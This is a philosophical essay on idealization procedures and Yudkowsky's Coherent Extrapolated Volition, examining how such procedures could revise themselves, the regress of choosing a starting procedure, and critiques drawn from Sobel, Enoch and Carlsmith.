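# Idealization procedures that revise themselves, and the regress of choosing how to idealize

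## Why an idealization procedure has to be chosen

An idealization procedure specifies how to work out what actual people would want under better conditions of thought, such as having more knowledge or more time to reflect. Moral philosophers have long used such procedures to say what is good for a person. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who held that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one of them for its own sake, that option does more for her well-being. Henry Sidgwick, John Harsanyi, John Rawls and Peter Railton all defended or developed accounts of this kind. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to machines, proposing that a very powerful AI act on what humanity would agree in wanting if it knew more, thought faster and had grown further together. CEV faces the same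 difficulty as the older theories, because somebody has to decide what the better conditions are.

### Fred and the boxes

Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred asked but hasn't helped him. Fred wanted box A only for the diamond, so he will be disappointed and wish he had chosen box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred wants, corrected for his mistake about the boxes, as opposed to what he decides.

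Nobody needs a theory of idealization to help Fred here, because the improved Fred differs from the real one in only one belief, there is a fact about where the diamond is, and Fred would accept the correction as soon as he looked inside.

Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people and must be stopped. In Yudkowsky's telling, an observer who could inspect Fred's mind would find that this is a rationalization and that Fred simply hates Steve. The observer would also find that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes one day to be free of it. If he hated Steve less, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing. Most readers will agree, but this correction differs in kind from supplying a fact about the boxes. The observer has weakened one of Fred's attitudes and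 left another alone, and could have done the reverse. Yudkowsky weakens the hatred because Fred himself wishes to hate less. That reason gives Fred's wishes about his own desires priority over the desires themselves, which is a view about persons.

Yudkowsky's last and much harder question for Fred is what the code of a safe AI should look like. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of computers. To answer, he would need years of education, would have to settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and might have to become smarter. Yudkowsky grants that Freds with slightly different histories would write different programs, and he doubts that today's Fred would recognize any of them. He calls this gap "distance". It is short if Fred would readily agree once someone explained the matter, medium if he would need long education and argument, and long if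 he would find the result incomprehensible.

The question "what would Fred want?" has one answer in the case of the boxes, on almost any reading, but in the case of the code the answer depends on the education, which someone must design. Calling a procedure "volition-extrapolating" also doesn't guarantee that it extrapolates anyone's volition. Yudkowsky imagines a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves, and anybody could give that procedure the same label.

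### What the designer has to settle

The first choice is whose minds the procedure includes. Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, starts from all living humans and leaves out other mammals and the dead. Part of the reasoning is that idealized living people could still decide to protect or include the others, if that turned out to be right. A reader's comment on the same page disputes that this boundary is obvious. Someone could as easily propose equal weight for every human who has ever lived, equal weight for every creature whose wishes a machine could plausibly extrapolate, or weight in proportion to present influence.

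Each improvement in an idealization procedure also has to be specified. Yudkowsky's version has three: more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and more self-knowledge together with some added self-control. Arbital acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. Arguments need a filter, because the things that would change a mind may include, in an example from LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition*, a pattern of rotating spirals that in effect hacks the brain. The entry proposes distinguishing valid arguments by conditions that people would themselves endorse, which leaves part of the specification to the people being idealized.

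Conflicts between people also call for a rule, and details of the rule that seem technical can decide the outcome. In 2004 Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote; he thought that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Arbital mentions philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which each party has limited influence and uses it on the decisions it cares about most. The parties bargain, so the model needs an assumption about what happens if they fail to agree. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting what follows if the assumption is that a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator.

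Say that 1% of people would really like to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Suppose for simplicity that any of the other 99% would, as dictator, create the good future. If that future is worth 1 to an ordinary person and an empty future is worth 0, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

With these numbers, the lottery is slightly worse than nothing for the 99%, even though giving each person an equal chance seems a fair place to start. They do better by giving the 1% all the resources in return for a promise to do no harm. If failure to agree left everybody with nothing instead of leading to the lottery, the 1% could still block a deal, but they could no longer threaten anyone with hell.

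Finally, the procedure has to stop somewhere. Yudkowsky's examples range from an extra week of thought about how to reach a banana to fifty years of growing up. Stopping early preserves mistakes that more thought would have removed, while stopping late produces minds that present people cannot understand and that Yudkowsky would hesitate to obey. For example, he does not think we should fill our lives with cheesecake now even if our unimaginably distant selves would probably value it hugely, for no reason we can grasp.

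Borrowing reflective equilibrium from ethics does not avoid these decisions. Reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's particular judgments and general principles have been adjusted until they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as mutual adjustment in the light of relevant arguments and theories, and as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. But describing the state does not specify a procedure for reaching it, and the formal model in Beisbart, Betz and Brun's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021) keeps the two separate. When a principle clashes with a judgment, a person can restore the fit by giving up either, and the goal of fit alone does not determine which. The method also starts from judgments that are already partly idealized. Knight's *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* points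 out that Rawls wanted it to work on "considered judgments", meaning judgments that people make under idealized circumstances and without errors.

### The charge of smuggled commitments

A designer who gives an AI a procedure for finding out what people would want may be taking sides through how she specifies it, though less visibly than if she had given the AI a list of values. A smuggled commitment is a contested philosophical view that shapes the result through the procedure's design without anyone having defended it.

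Yudkowsky gives a good example of this problem in his own proposal. Suppose the procedure extrapolates each person separately and gives each what his or her own idealized self wants. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human; that idea comes from its parents and, in a different sense, its genes. Yudkowsky fears that a procedure working from the infant's mind alone would produce a sort of super-infant that never becomes a human adult. If the procedure instead works from humanity collectively, the views of parents and everyone else also count, and they will probably want the child to grow up. The same infant could therefore have a different future under each design, and choosing between them depends on the moral question of whether others may shape a person's life without that person's consent. Yudkowsky chose the collective version. He writes, "The decision to hand decisions to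 humanity is still a decision," and admits that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to build something that allows coercion.

Philosophers have pressed a more general form of the charge against theories of well-being. Sobel discusses David Enoch's argument, which uses the example of a watch. It makes sense to change a watch's battery before reading the time, because there is a correct time for the watch to match. If the watch's reading determined what time it was, a fresh battery would be no improvement. Enoch likewise asks why theorists would improve a person's desires at all if her idealized desires make things good for her, rather than just help her detect what was already good. He suspects that theorists idealize because actual desires give answers they dislike, so that the procedure is rigged to fit a standard they officially reject.

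Sobel replies that some improvements need no such hidden standard. A person may not want pineapple even though she would love it if she tried it. More information gives her a better grasp of what the option would be like, and her desires should be about the real option. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The experimenters clear her palate between samples and vary the order, and they can do this without favouring any flavour. He adds that anyone trying to rig the result would be unlikely to choose full information, since nobody can say much about what a fully informed person would want.

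This seems right about information, and it covers Fred's boxes completely, but it does much less to settle the rest of the specification. Understanding the options better does not determine whether infants should be extrapolated individually, or what happens when bargaining fails. Sobel was defending accounts of one person's good and did not need to answer those questions, but a designer acting for humanity does. The dispute continued even about a single person's good. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a rejoinder to Sobel, returns to the observation that philosophers who ground values in our responses rarely count all our actual responses and instead privilege some.

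### Letting the idealized people choose

Yudkowsky's proposed solution is to let the procedure revise itself. In CEV, the idealized people can rewrite the procedure that idealized them, as well as answer questions through it. Arbital suggests that if the ancient Greeks had programmed their values into a superintelligence, they would have had it pursue glorious death in battle. They would have done better to give it a question whose answer could correct their values. But a Greek designer's idea of what makes a person wiser would also have been shaped by Greek culture, so the procedure should be open to correction along with the values it produces. One can try to justify a procedure without appeal to anyone's attitudes, by what people now prefer, or by what they would prefer once idealized. Self-revision relies on the third kind of justification.

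Put carelessly, the idea is a circle: the right way to idealize people is whatever people would choose if they were idealized in the right way. Yudkowsky saw this. You cannot ask what definition of "flongy", a nonsense word, you would choose if you were flongier. You can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, and then ask the resulting, somewhat wiser person for the next definition. That replaces the circle with a series of rounds, which a short formula describes:

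P(n+1) = E(P(n), h)

P(n) is the procedure used in round n. The letter h stands for people's beliefs and desires and how they would respond to experience and argument. These facts are the same in every round. E, the runner, is whatever executes P(n) on h, asks "which procedure should come next?" and reads the output as P(n+1). The series starts from P(0), the initial dynamic, which the designers choose before anyone has been idealized. If they used an earlier procedure to choose it, one can ask who chose that procedure, and so on backwards. This is the regress of idealization.

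A fixed point is a procedure that revision leaves unchanged, so that E(P, h) = P. A procedure is self-ratifying if its idealized agents choose it when asked which procedure to use. Such a procedure is a fixed point as long as the runner reads the agents' answer correctly. The basin of a fixed point is the set of starting procedures from which revision ends at that point.

A ten-member club that can vote on its own voting rule shows all of this on a small scale. Six members want decisions by simple majority, and four, including the chair, want unanimity. Every year the club uses its current rule to choose next year's rule, and if no proposal passes, the old rule stays. Under simple majority, the six win and majority rule continues. Under unanimity, the six cannot get the other four to agree to a change, so unanimity continues. Both rules are fixed points. If the club starts with a rule under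 which the chair decides alone, the chair picks unanimity and the club stays with it. If the club starts with a rule under which a committee of three decides, and two of the three belong to the six, the committee picks simple majority and the club stays with that. "Chair decides" and "unanimity" are therefore in one basin, and "committee decides" and "simple majority" are in the other. The members and their opinions, the h of the formula, are the same in every case.

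Anyone who relies on self-revision to answer the charge has to ask whether revision settles and whether the result depends on where it started. Revision may never settle. If the older members of a club always give the vote to the newer ones when in charge, and the newer ones always give it back, the rule changes every year forever. If every reasonable start led to the same fixed point, a designer's prejudices in P(0) would hardly matter, because they wouldn't affect the result. The club of ten settles within a year from each of the four starts, but the rule it settles on depends on the first rule chosen.

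## How coherent extrapolated volition was meant to rewrite itself

Two clauses at the end of Yudkowsky's definition let CEV revise itself. Yudkowsky wants humanity's wish to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". The first clause lets people decide which of their desires count, and the second lets them replace the whole procedure.

### Choosing which desires count

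Under "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", a person's volition includes only the desires and traits the person would want it to include. Fred, for example, hates Steve and wishes he didn't. The AI first works out whether Fred wants the hatred to count towards his volition, then what sort of AI his volition favours. If it answered the second question first, with the hatred still counted, Fred might favour an AI that respects people's hatreds, and that AI could then make his hatred a permanent part of his volition.

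Yudkowsky treats the clause as a special case of a broader requirement that a Friendly AI (his name for a powerful AI that does something good for humanity) be consistent under reflection. Roughly, this means the AI would not choose to be different if it examined itself. He lists the clause separately only because the AI needs this answer before the others.

The wording doesn't specify which version of Fred decides. Fred may be proud of hating Steve today, but after thinking about it for a year, he might want to be rid of the hatred. Because the clause refers to what Fred would want, it seems to require a somewhat idealized Fred, whom the AI has to construct before it knows which of his desires belong in the idealization. Yudkowsky generally handles such circularity by repeating the process until the answers stop changing, as with the definition of wisdom. The designers still have to specify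 a provisional Fred for the first round.

### One round of revision

Yudkowsky says he "arbitrarily" uses the phrase "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" for the procedure's ability to "renormalize, rewrite itself, or replace itself entirely". A renormalization is a round in which the procedure rewrites or replaces itself according to its own output. In the formula P(n+1) = E(P(n), h), the clause about desires governs how P(n) uses the facts in h, and the clause about interpretation lets whoever runs the procedure treat its output as P(n+1). Without the clause about interpretation, CEV would produce goals or advice but stay as its designers wrote it, like an ordinary idealization procedure.

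Yudkowsky imagines a round starting with an AI that has a complete readout of each person's brain, or at least an approximate model of each mind, along with facts the person doesn't know, such as which box holds the diamond. The AI then predicts how these minds would change if they knew more and had more time to think and grow up. It also has to predict how people would affect each other, because Yudkowsky doesn't want the person you would become to make all your decisions in isolation.

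Nobody could compute this exactly. Yudkowsky describes the exact version to define what the AI should approximate, and he expects the AI to estimate a range of outcomes for humanity as a whole. For example, it might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition. He thinks that could be enough to write a successor to the first procedure. The AI also looks ahead to what people will later value, but its own actions will strongly shape that future, so its prediction and its output depend on each other. In 2004 he was still looking for a sequence of steps that would avoid an infinite recursion.

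The designers must next choose a question for the idealized people to answer, and that choice limits the answers they can give. Yudkowsky offers three versions, from narrowest to broadest: what procedure for extrapolating a volition we would want, what the code of a Friendly AI should look like, and what code humanity wants to run. The narrowest can only produce another idealization procedure, while the broadest can produce a program that extrapolates nobody's wishes and isn't a Friendly AI of any kind. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity might prefer such a program.

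One of his own examples shows how an answer becomes new code and can change who decides in every later round. The first procedure covers only living humans. Suppose that idealized humans mostly agree that chimpanzees should have a say as well. The AI then writes a procedure that covers humans and chimpanzees, and runs it in place of the old one. The next question, perhaps whether to admit gorillas or to remove the chimpanzees again, goes to humans and chimpanzees together, who may answer it differently from humans alone.

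Yudkowsky writes that the idealized people might also produce a constitution, a legislative procedure or a different superintelligence. He guesses that the first successor will contain a bill of rights, which might bind every later system even if people change their minds. He refuses to write the rights into the initial design himself because he would expect to get at least three out of ten wrong. He also considers a much worse result, in which a selfish 80% of humanity rewrites the procedure to include only themselves. He calls this "a real possibility" and declines to block it in advance, partly because a designer who tries may also block something that made more sense than she thought.

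The AI may also shut itself down. If people's idealized wish is that no AI should act on their idealized wishes, the AI replaces itself with something they do want, or undergoes what Yudkowsky calls an orderly shutdown. His example is an AI that learns to predict people well, and then predicts that they wouldn't want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them. This differs from a shutdown in which the AI finds people's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate. Yudkowsky is proud that the first kind of exit needs no special clause, since it follows from doing what people want. But it depends on the procedure reading people correctly. If a badly designed initial procedure wrongly found that people were content with it, the AI would neither replace itself nor shut down.

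### A way to begin and a place to live

Partway through the paper, Yudkowsky notices that he has been mixing up two purposes for CEV. It could be a starting procedure for finding out what arrangement people want, or it could be the arrangement itself, which would go on shaping people's lives and which he calls a "Nice Place to Live". He says the purpose of the starting procedure "is not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want".

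If people did live under CEV for a long time, Yudkowsky would also want it to choose background conditions for human life rather than optimize every detail. These conditions would work like laws of nature. Ageing is a current example, and one he would like to change. He would want the new conditions to be understandable, and few enough that anyone could learn them all in a reasonable time.

He leaves these rules out of the initial procedure because they complicate the program and are guesses that may be wrong. They also matter only if humanity wants to live inside CEV at all, and a decent initial procedure should be able to work them out itself. He adds that some rules are harder to remove than to add. This last reason seems to me the most relevant to self-revision, because if later rounds could easily delete a bad rule, including a few guesses would do little harm.

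Noticing this led Yudkowsky to revise his proposal, made two pages earlier, that CEV should need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to keep it away from one. He now thought that such rules belonged mainly to the lasting arrangement and should appear in the initial one only if they didn't make it too hard to rewrite. A requirement to compromise, for instance, is hard to abolish if abolishing it takes a compromise. He also rejected an initial arrangement that grants each individual's own wish, because he thought separate individuals would have no way to redesign the whole. He wanted "a sufficiently strong win" to be able to rewrite everything.

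He doesn't say how strong that is, and the choice is difficult. If a 60% majority is enough, people can escape a designer's mistake fairly easily, but the selfish 80% can also shut out everyone else. A 90% threshold would protect the other 20%, but it would also let any group larger than 10% keep a mistake they liked in place.

In the same passage Yudkowsky exclaims that his essay is already obsolete. He withdrew only his account of where certain rules belonged, though readers have sometimes thought he gave up CEV straight after publishing it. He did add that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005, but Arbital still defends it. He also did not keep the two purposes fully apart afterwards. Near the end of the paper he says the best plan he can imagine is for humanity to live under CEV for a while, as a breathing space in which to grow up.

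### What Yudkowsky conceded about the start

Yudkowsky thinks self-revision means that designers "do not need to get the dynamic exactly right the first time", where "dynamic" is his word for a procedure. They do need to get it fairly right. "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," he writes, so to find out what humanity wants, the initial dynamic must be well defined in an engineering sense and already able to answer extremely complex questions. He compares it to an AI that improves its own code, which must be clever enough to make the first improvement. Designers could work on the initial dynamic for years, and it could fix obvious faults in itself before attempting a complete rewrite. Self-revision therefore lowers the standard for the initial dynamic from optimal to satisfactory. But the designers have to decide what is satisfactory, since there are no idealized people to ask before the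 first round.

Yudkowsky also concedes that satisfactory starting points might not lead to the same place. They "may fall into different self-consistent attractors", or "they may all converge to essentially the same endpoint". An attractor here is a fixed point together with its basin. He doesn't argue that convergence is more likely. He gives reasons why people's wishes might come to agree within a single procedure, such as that many disagreements rest on mistakes of fact, but these don't show whether two different procedures would agree.

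If several endpoints turn out to be good enough, each optimal by its own criterion, Yudkowsky's response is "okay. Whatever", so long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live. That condition needs a standard too. An endpoint that is optimal by its own criterion will presumably also count as a nice place by that criterion, so the condition can exclude an endpoint only if we apply an outside standard. This could be the standard of people today, the designers, or people idealized by some other procedure.

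Yudkowsky also acknowledges that the designers' choices "may have a huge impact on the ultimate destiny of the human species", though he adds that a bird chirping outside their window may have one too. Chance effects of this sort are less troubling, because they don't favour anyone's moral philosophy. But Yudkowsky says that the designers' choices will make huge differences "not just because of the butterfly effect". Even if they are nice people who base the AI on all of humanity, it matters how they do so. He then remarks that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision.

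His defence is that the designers can at least try to be fair, and that their choices won't look like politics. They will choose mathematical viewpoints, optimization targets and training games, and the initial dynamic won't mention Democrats or Republicans. I don't find it very reassuring that the choices won't look political. The rule for what happens when bargaining fails is also a technical choice that mentions no party, and with the numbers in the earlier example it could let 1% of people take everything.

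### Surveying the possible starts

If the rewriting has several possible endpoints, Yudkowsky suggests that a CEV might survey the "space" of initial dynamics and self-consistent final dynamics to see whether one obviously stands out as best. It would extrapolate the opinions that "humane philosophers" might have of that space. He uses "humane" to mean what human beings wish they were, as opposed to what they are.

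The survey's judges come out of an idealization procedure. To report what humane philosophers would think, the AI must first know what makes a philosopher humane and how to predict her opinions after she has studied the options. To work this out, it would presumably use the procedure it is already running, which is one of the procedures under review. Having the designers pick the philosophers wouldn't help. Yudkowsky says elsewhere in the paper that designers who wrote their own criteria of wisdom and kindness into a search for leaders would be taking over the world by proxy.

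Suppose the ten-member club also holds a survey before changing anything. It looks at all four starting rules and the two rules they lead to, then adopts whichever of the two its current rule selects. The chair still selects unanimity and the committee still selects simple majority, so the survey doesn't change the outcome.

The survey could make a difference if the chair lacked foresight. Suppose that under unanimity the club would never repair its roof, because one member always votes against spending money. Each year the chair thinks only about next year's rule, so he never considers the roof. When he sees from the survey what the club would be like after twenty years of unanimity, he chooses simple majority. The survey has moved "chair decides" from one basin to the other by giving the chair information that he himself finds relevant. This seems to be an advantage over revising one step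 at a time, but the chair is still the judge. His role stops mattering only if the committee and the other reasonable judges would pick the same endpoint, which may be what Yudkowsky has in mind when he speaks of one that obviously stands out.

Designers could also compare procedures themselves, but Yudkowsky limits this. He would let the AI try more than one plausible definition of what humanity "wants" if the first gives no coherent answer. The search must be small and look only for coherence, and it should accept an adequate result rather than seek the best one. In his example, the AI varies how far it extrapolates people and tries two orders for the steps. If neither works, the AI should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in this sense, and fail.

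He worries more about designers who look at the results and try again when they dislike them. He would allow about three tries and says that this amounts to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. The figure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, since one bit is a choice between two:

log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6, and log₂ 16 = 4.

Someone who picks the most agreeable of sixteen outcomes therefore has four bits of influence, and Yudkowsky thinks anyone should be extremely reluctant to go that far. The measure leaves out the influence used in choosing which options to list. A designer who considers only three procedures, all of which suit her philosophy, has used at most 1.6 bits by this count, even though she has already excluded every other procedure.

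Yudkowsky gives a different answer in an undated remark quoted in LessWrong's entry on CEV. Where there are multiple attractors, he says, the AI should hold "satisficing avenues" (ones that are good enough) open and "not try to decide itself". This fits his view in 2004 that CEV should leave options open where humanity's future depends on decisions it has not yet made. The AI would not have to identify the best endpoint, but it would still need a standard for which endpoints are good enough, and some procedure has to be in force until the choice is made. Similarly, the club can put off choosing between unanimity and simple majority, but it still needs a rule for counting votes if a vote on the roof comes up in the meantime.

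### What has to be settled before the first round

The table lists the main decisions designers must make before they can first run CEV, and what Yudkowsky says about each in the 2004 paper.

| What designers must decide | Yudkowsky's position in 2004 |
|---|---|
| Whose minds count | All humans alive at the time |
| How closely the AI models them | Closely enough to predict humanity as a whole, if possible without making simulations that are themselves conscious |
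| What improvements it applies | More knowledge, more and better thought, growth towards the people we wish we were, and life among other people |
| How far it extrapolates | Far enough for wishes to agree, with less trust in results that present people couldn't understand |
| Which step comes first | Whether a desire counts, and then what AI the person would want |
| How it combines people's wishes | By their strength and clarity as well as by numbers, with an unspecified threshold for rewriting everything |
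| What question it puts | Anything from "which extrapolation procedure?" to "which code does humanity want to run?" |
| What it does with the answer | Run the new code, or shut down |
| When it gives up | When people's wishes are too unpredictable, or nowhere agree |

Some of these apparent engineering matters involve moral questions. To forbid the AI from creating conscious simulations, the designers need a view about which simulations would be conscious. Yudkowsky worries that this restriction could bias the results or stop the extrapolation from starting. It might even prevent the AI from working out what people would decide about that question. He asked readers to raise the problem with him again in a year.

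The designers can't leave everything to later rounds, because they must first choose whose minds to extrapolate. Arbital's argument for leaving out other mammals is that idealized humans could include them later, but this works equally well for a much smaller starting group. The people who build the AI could extrapolate only themselves and argue that their idealized selves would include everyone else if that were right. Any group can say this about the people it leaves out, so the possibility of later revision is no reason to choose one starting group over another.

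Arbital acknowledges the problem and answers it with considerations of fairness and politics. Including everyone alive sets a simple boundary that people can agree on without discussion. Living people, unlike other mammals and the dead, can also support the project or get angry if somebody tries to take over the world. Small children and tribes that have never heard of AI can't either, but Arbital includes them because ignoring powerless living people would be unkind, their relatives might object, and they will be around in the future that the AI shapes. These reasons seem sensible to me, but designers have to accept them before the first round, and someone who gives great weight to the dead or to animals could reject them.

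### Later accounts of CEV

Nick Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* (2010) presented the proposal to machine ethics, the field that looks for ways to make future intelligent machines benefit people. In his account, designers should build a system that discovers what goals we would, on reflection, want it to have, rather than program a particular normative theory into an AI. The approach is meta-level because designers supply a way of finding the goals and leave the goals open. Tarleton describes parts of the proposal as underspecified.

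Tarleton's summary claims less about revision than the 2004 paper does. A system can discover what goals people would want without ever changing how it discovers them. Yudkowsky's phrase "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" also let people revise the method of discovery, and then the method of revising it. Someone could accept Tarleton's reason for not programming in a moral theory and still want the method of discovery to stay fixed.

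Arbital, whose page on CEV dates from about 2016, says even less about rewriting. Neither of the two clauses from 2004 appears in its definition. The page says CEV "involves recursion" and refers in passing to the first time the AI rewrites itself. It emphasizes agreement more. Two honest scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can both accept experiment as a way to settle it, and the page expresses the hope that people who disagree about values could accept CEV in the same spirit before anyone knows the result. The comparison works best where people already agree on what good reflection is, as the scientists agree on what a good experiment is. People who disagree about what good reflection is will also disagree about where CEV should start.

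The larger change is in when to use CEV. In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted CEV to be the starting point for a Friendly AI. By the time of the Arbital page, he thought a project's first AI should carry out a limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger, and that CEV might be something everyone could agree on for the second. He also put more stress on how much has to work before CEV can first rewrite itself. He thought even phrases like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" were complicated and value-laden, so designers might first have to build an AI that could learn what they meant by their instructions, and then tell it to do CEV.

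Arbital also adds checks in case most people turn out to be selfish even after idealization. The AI first extrapolates everyone. It then extrapolates only the project's contributors, weighted by their contribution, and gives them a yes-or-no vote on the first result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people's decision-making that would disregard others entirely if given unchecked power. The contributors vote on this second result, and if they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely.

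In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who tampers with CEV to make it come out "right" may as well abandon it. But he allowed designers to refuse a bad result and try something else, such as starting from an idealized human with a push towards altruism. The Arbital version includes the refusal and the alternative in the plan beforehand, so designers have less room to improvise after seeing a result they dislike. They also have more to settle before the first round, including how to measure a contribution and what counts as a lack of concern for others. This version also gives contributors a power that other people don't have, although Yudkowsky said in 2004 that programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else.

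In his 2023 note on the same page, he accepts Cederborg's point about the random dictator and writes that anyone who can't reliably see such a problem isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, "potentially including Eliezer". He adds that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt, even with a long time to think. The problem matters for self-revision because the dictator rule would already be in force during the first round. The 1% who want a hell for everyone else could use their bargaining power to shape the next procedure, and nothing guarantees that the victims could ever vote the rule out.

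More recently, Yudkowsky seems to have written mainly about other things. None of the five posts he published on LessWrong between November 2025 and early May 2026 has CEV in its title, and the April 2026 post is called *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

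## Three ways to stop the regress

CEV's designers have to choose the first procedure themselves, whatever later rounds do to it. They can always stop deliberating and pick one, just as the ten-member club could draw its first voting rule from a hat. It is harder to say what would justify stopping there. Five premises lead to the conclusion that nothing would:

1. Different idealization procedures can give different accounts of what a person would want.
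2. A procedure has authority over the person only if something justifies using it rather than the others.
3. Only someone's attitudes towards procedures could supply that justification.
4. Attitudes towards procedures can be mistaken, so they justify a procedure only after they have been through idealization.
5. Idealizing an attitude takes a procedure, and premise 2 applies to that procedure as well.

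So every procedure depends on another for its justification, and none ever gets it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three ways of choosing a procedure, and each suggests a reply. Someone who looks for a procedure that is right regardless of anybody's attitudes denies premise 3. Someone who relies on the views people already hold about procedures denies premise 4. Someone who appeals to what people would choose once idealized can accept all five premises and argue that the resulting chain does no harm.

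Carlsmith challenges the view that a person's idealized attitudes make things valuable for her, so there is no further fact for those attitudes to get right. A designer who believes in independent moral facts can reject premise 3 and choose the procedure most likely to discover them, but she then needs a way to identify that procedure.

### Full information

Giving people full information is the best candidate for a procedure that needs nobody's endorsement. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a simple robot with no feelings. Sobel describes a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Information corrects both of them, as it corrected Fred about the boxes. Carlsmith also sees a deeper reason to favour full information. If there are no independent facts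 about value, a person who knows everything else has nothing left to find out, so what she wants is up to her.

This reason is weaker when a person's own attitudes conflict. Carlsmith contrasts humans with an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in a separate part of its program. Engineers could add any amount of knowledge while keeping the goal fixed, and they could read the goal without idealizing the robot. Humans have no separate part that stores their goals. Carlsmith's Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, thinks it is fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and sees no moral difference between the cases. He has to give up one of these views, and he could know every fact about suits, children and charities without learning which one. The designer of an idealization procedure could have him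 drop the view he holds most weakly, or the one whose loss leaves the simplest principles, but would need to justify either rule.

She might borrow her rules from subjects where people can check the answers. If simple theories do well in physics, perhaps ethics should favour simple principles. Carlsmith objects that simplicity is worth favouring in physics because it helps physicists find the truth, and that this reason doesn't apply where there is no independent truth to find.

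Enoch's *Why idealize?* (2005) turned this difficulty into the general challenge behind his example of the watch. If results count as right only because a procedure produced them, nobody can defend the procedure by saying that it gets things right.

The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) gives a reason to idealize that doesn't require an independent truth. Under a naive relativism, whatever a person disapproves of is wrong for her, so she can never be mistaken, which makes moral progress impossible and reflection pointless. Idealization makes it possible for her to be mistaken. This is a good reason to have some gap between what people think and what is right for them, but almost any procedure would create one, including Yudkowsky's potted plant.

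An analogy with colour suggests a better reply to Enoch. Even if being red is only a matter of looking red to people, what matters is how things look in daylight, so a white shirt doesn't turn red under a red lamp. People can defend the daylight condition without appealing to colour facts beyond human responses, because they already use colour words that way. If they similarly assume calm and knowledge when they talk about a person's good, idealization may need no further defence. But this defence relies on an existing human practice, so it doesn't provide a procedure that is right regardless of attitudes. It also works best where the practice is uniform, and people agree far more about daylight than about how much self-control an idealized person should have.

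Even a designer who settled on full information would still have to work out what the informed people want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a complete record of behaviour is not enough. They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function, which represents what someone wants, and a planner, which represents how she turns wants into actions:

behaviour = planner(reward)

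An observer sees only a person's choices. Suppose Fred always picks box A. He may want what is in it and be good at getting what he wants. He may want to avoid box A but reliably do the opposite of what would achieve that. Or he may want nothing and pick it by reflex. If the details are filled in suitably, all three explanations predict the same choices, including those nobody has observed yet. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that absurd explanations of this kind come close to being the simplest possible. An observer can rule them out only with a normative assumption, such as that someone who regrets a choice has probably made a mistake.

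CEV's AI would ideally have a readout of Fred's brain as well as a record of his behaviour. That would help, but someone must still decide which brain processes count as desires and which as errors. Some of these decisions are easy, since hardly anyone would accept that Fred systematically does the opposite of what he wants. Classing his hatred of Steve as an error rather than a desire is more contentious.

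Full information also doesn't distinguish learning from brainwashing. One neutral test would be to distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its message, as hypnosis might. But that test would also count against people's attachment to their home towns, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. Other influences pass the test and still look suspect. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that reliably turns altruists into egoists. Full information presumably includes this novel. An altruist who hears about it beforehand may call it brainwashing, but after reading it she will say that it opened her eyes.

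Anyone who knew everything would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who urges him to give up a world of happy puppies for one full of tiny mirrored machines that compute something he lacks the concepts to understand. This larger Carlsmith may have seen something precious, or may have become an alien with a human ancestor. Few people would consult a dog's all-knowing successor before deciding whether to put the dog down, and Carlsmith asks why the human case should be different.

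### What people already think about procedures

The altruist can avoid the novel if her present distrust of it counts. On this approach, the designer asks what procedures people use or trust now, and uses their answers to decide how to idealize them. Yudkowsky's formula partly follows this approach, since it has people grow towards the people they wish they were. The approach also gives Giovanni's designer a reason for her rule, since she can have him resolve the conflict however he already thinks conflicts should be resolved. Carlsmith raises three objections to this approach.

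People may be as conflicted about procedures as they are about everything else. Carlsmith imagines that Bob would set up a different kind of moral parliament depending on the weather, his breakfast or the order in which he had read certain books. If Bob is asked which choice represents him best, his answer may depend on the same circumstances. Another procedure could settle the matter, but he is also divided about which one to use. How much this matters depends on how divided he is. If he wavers between two kinds of parliament but rejects hypnosis in every mood, his present views at least narrow the choice.

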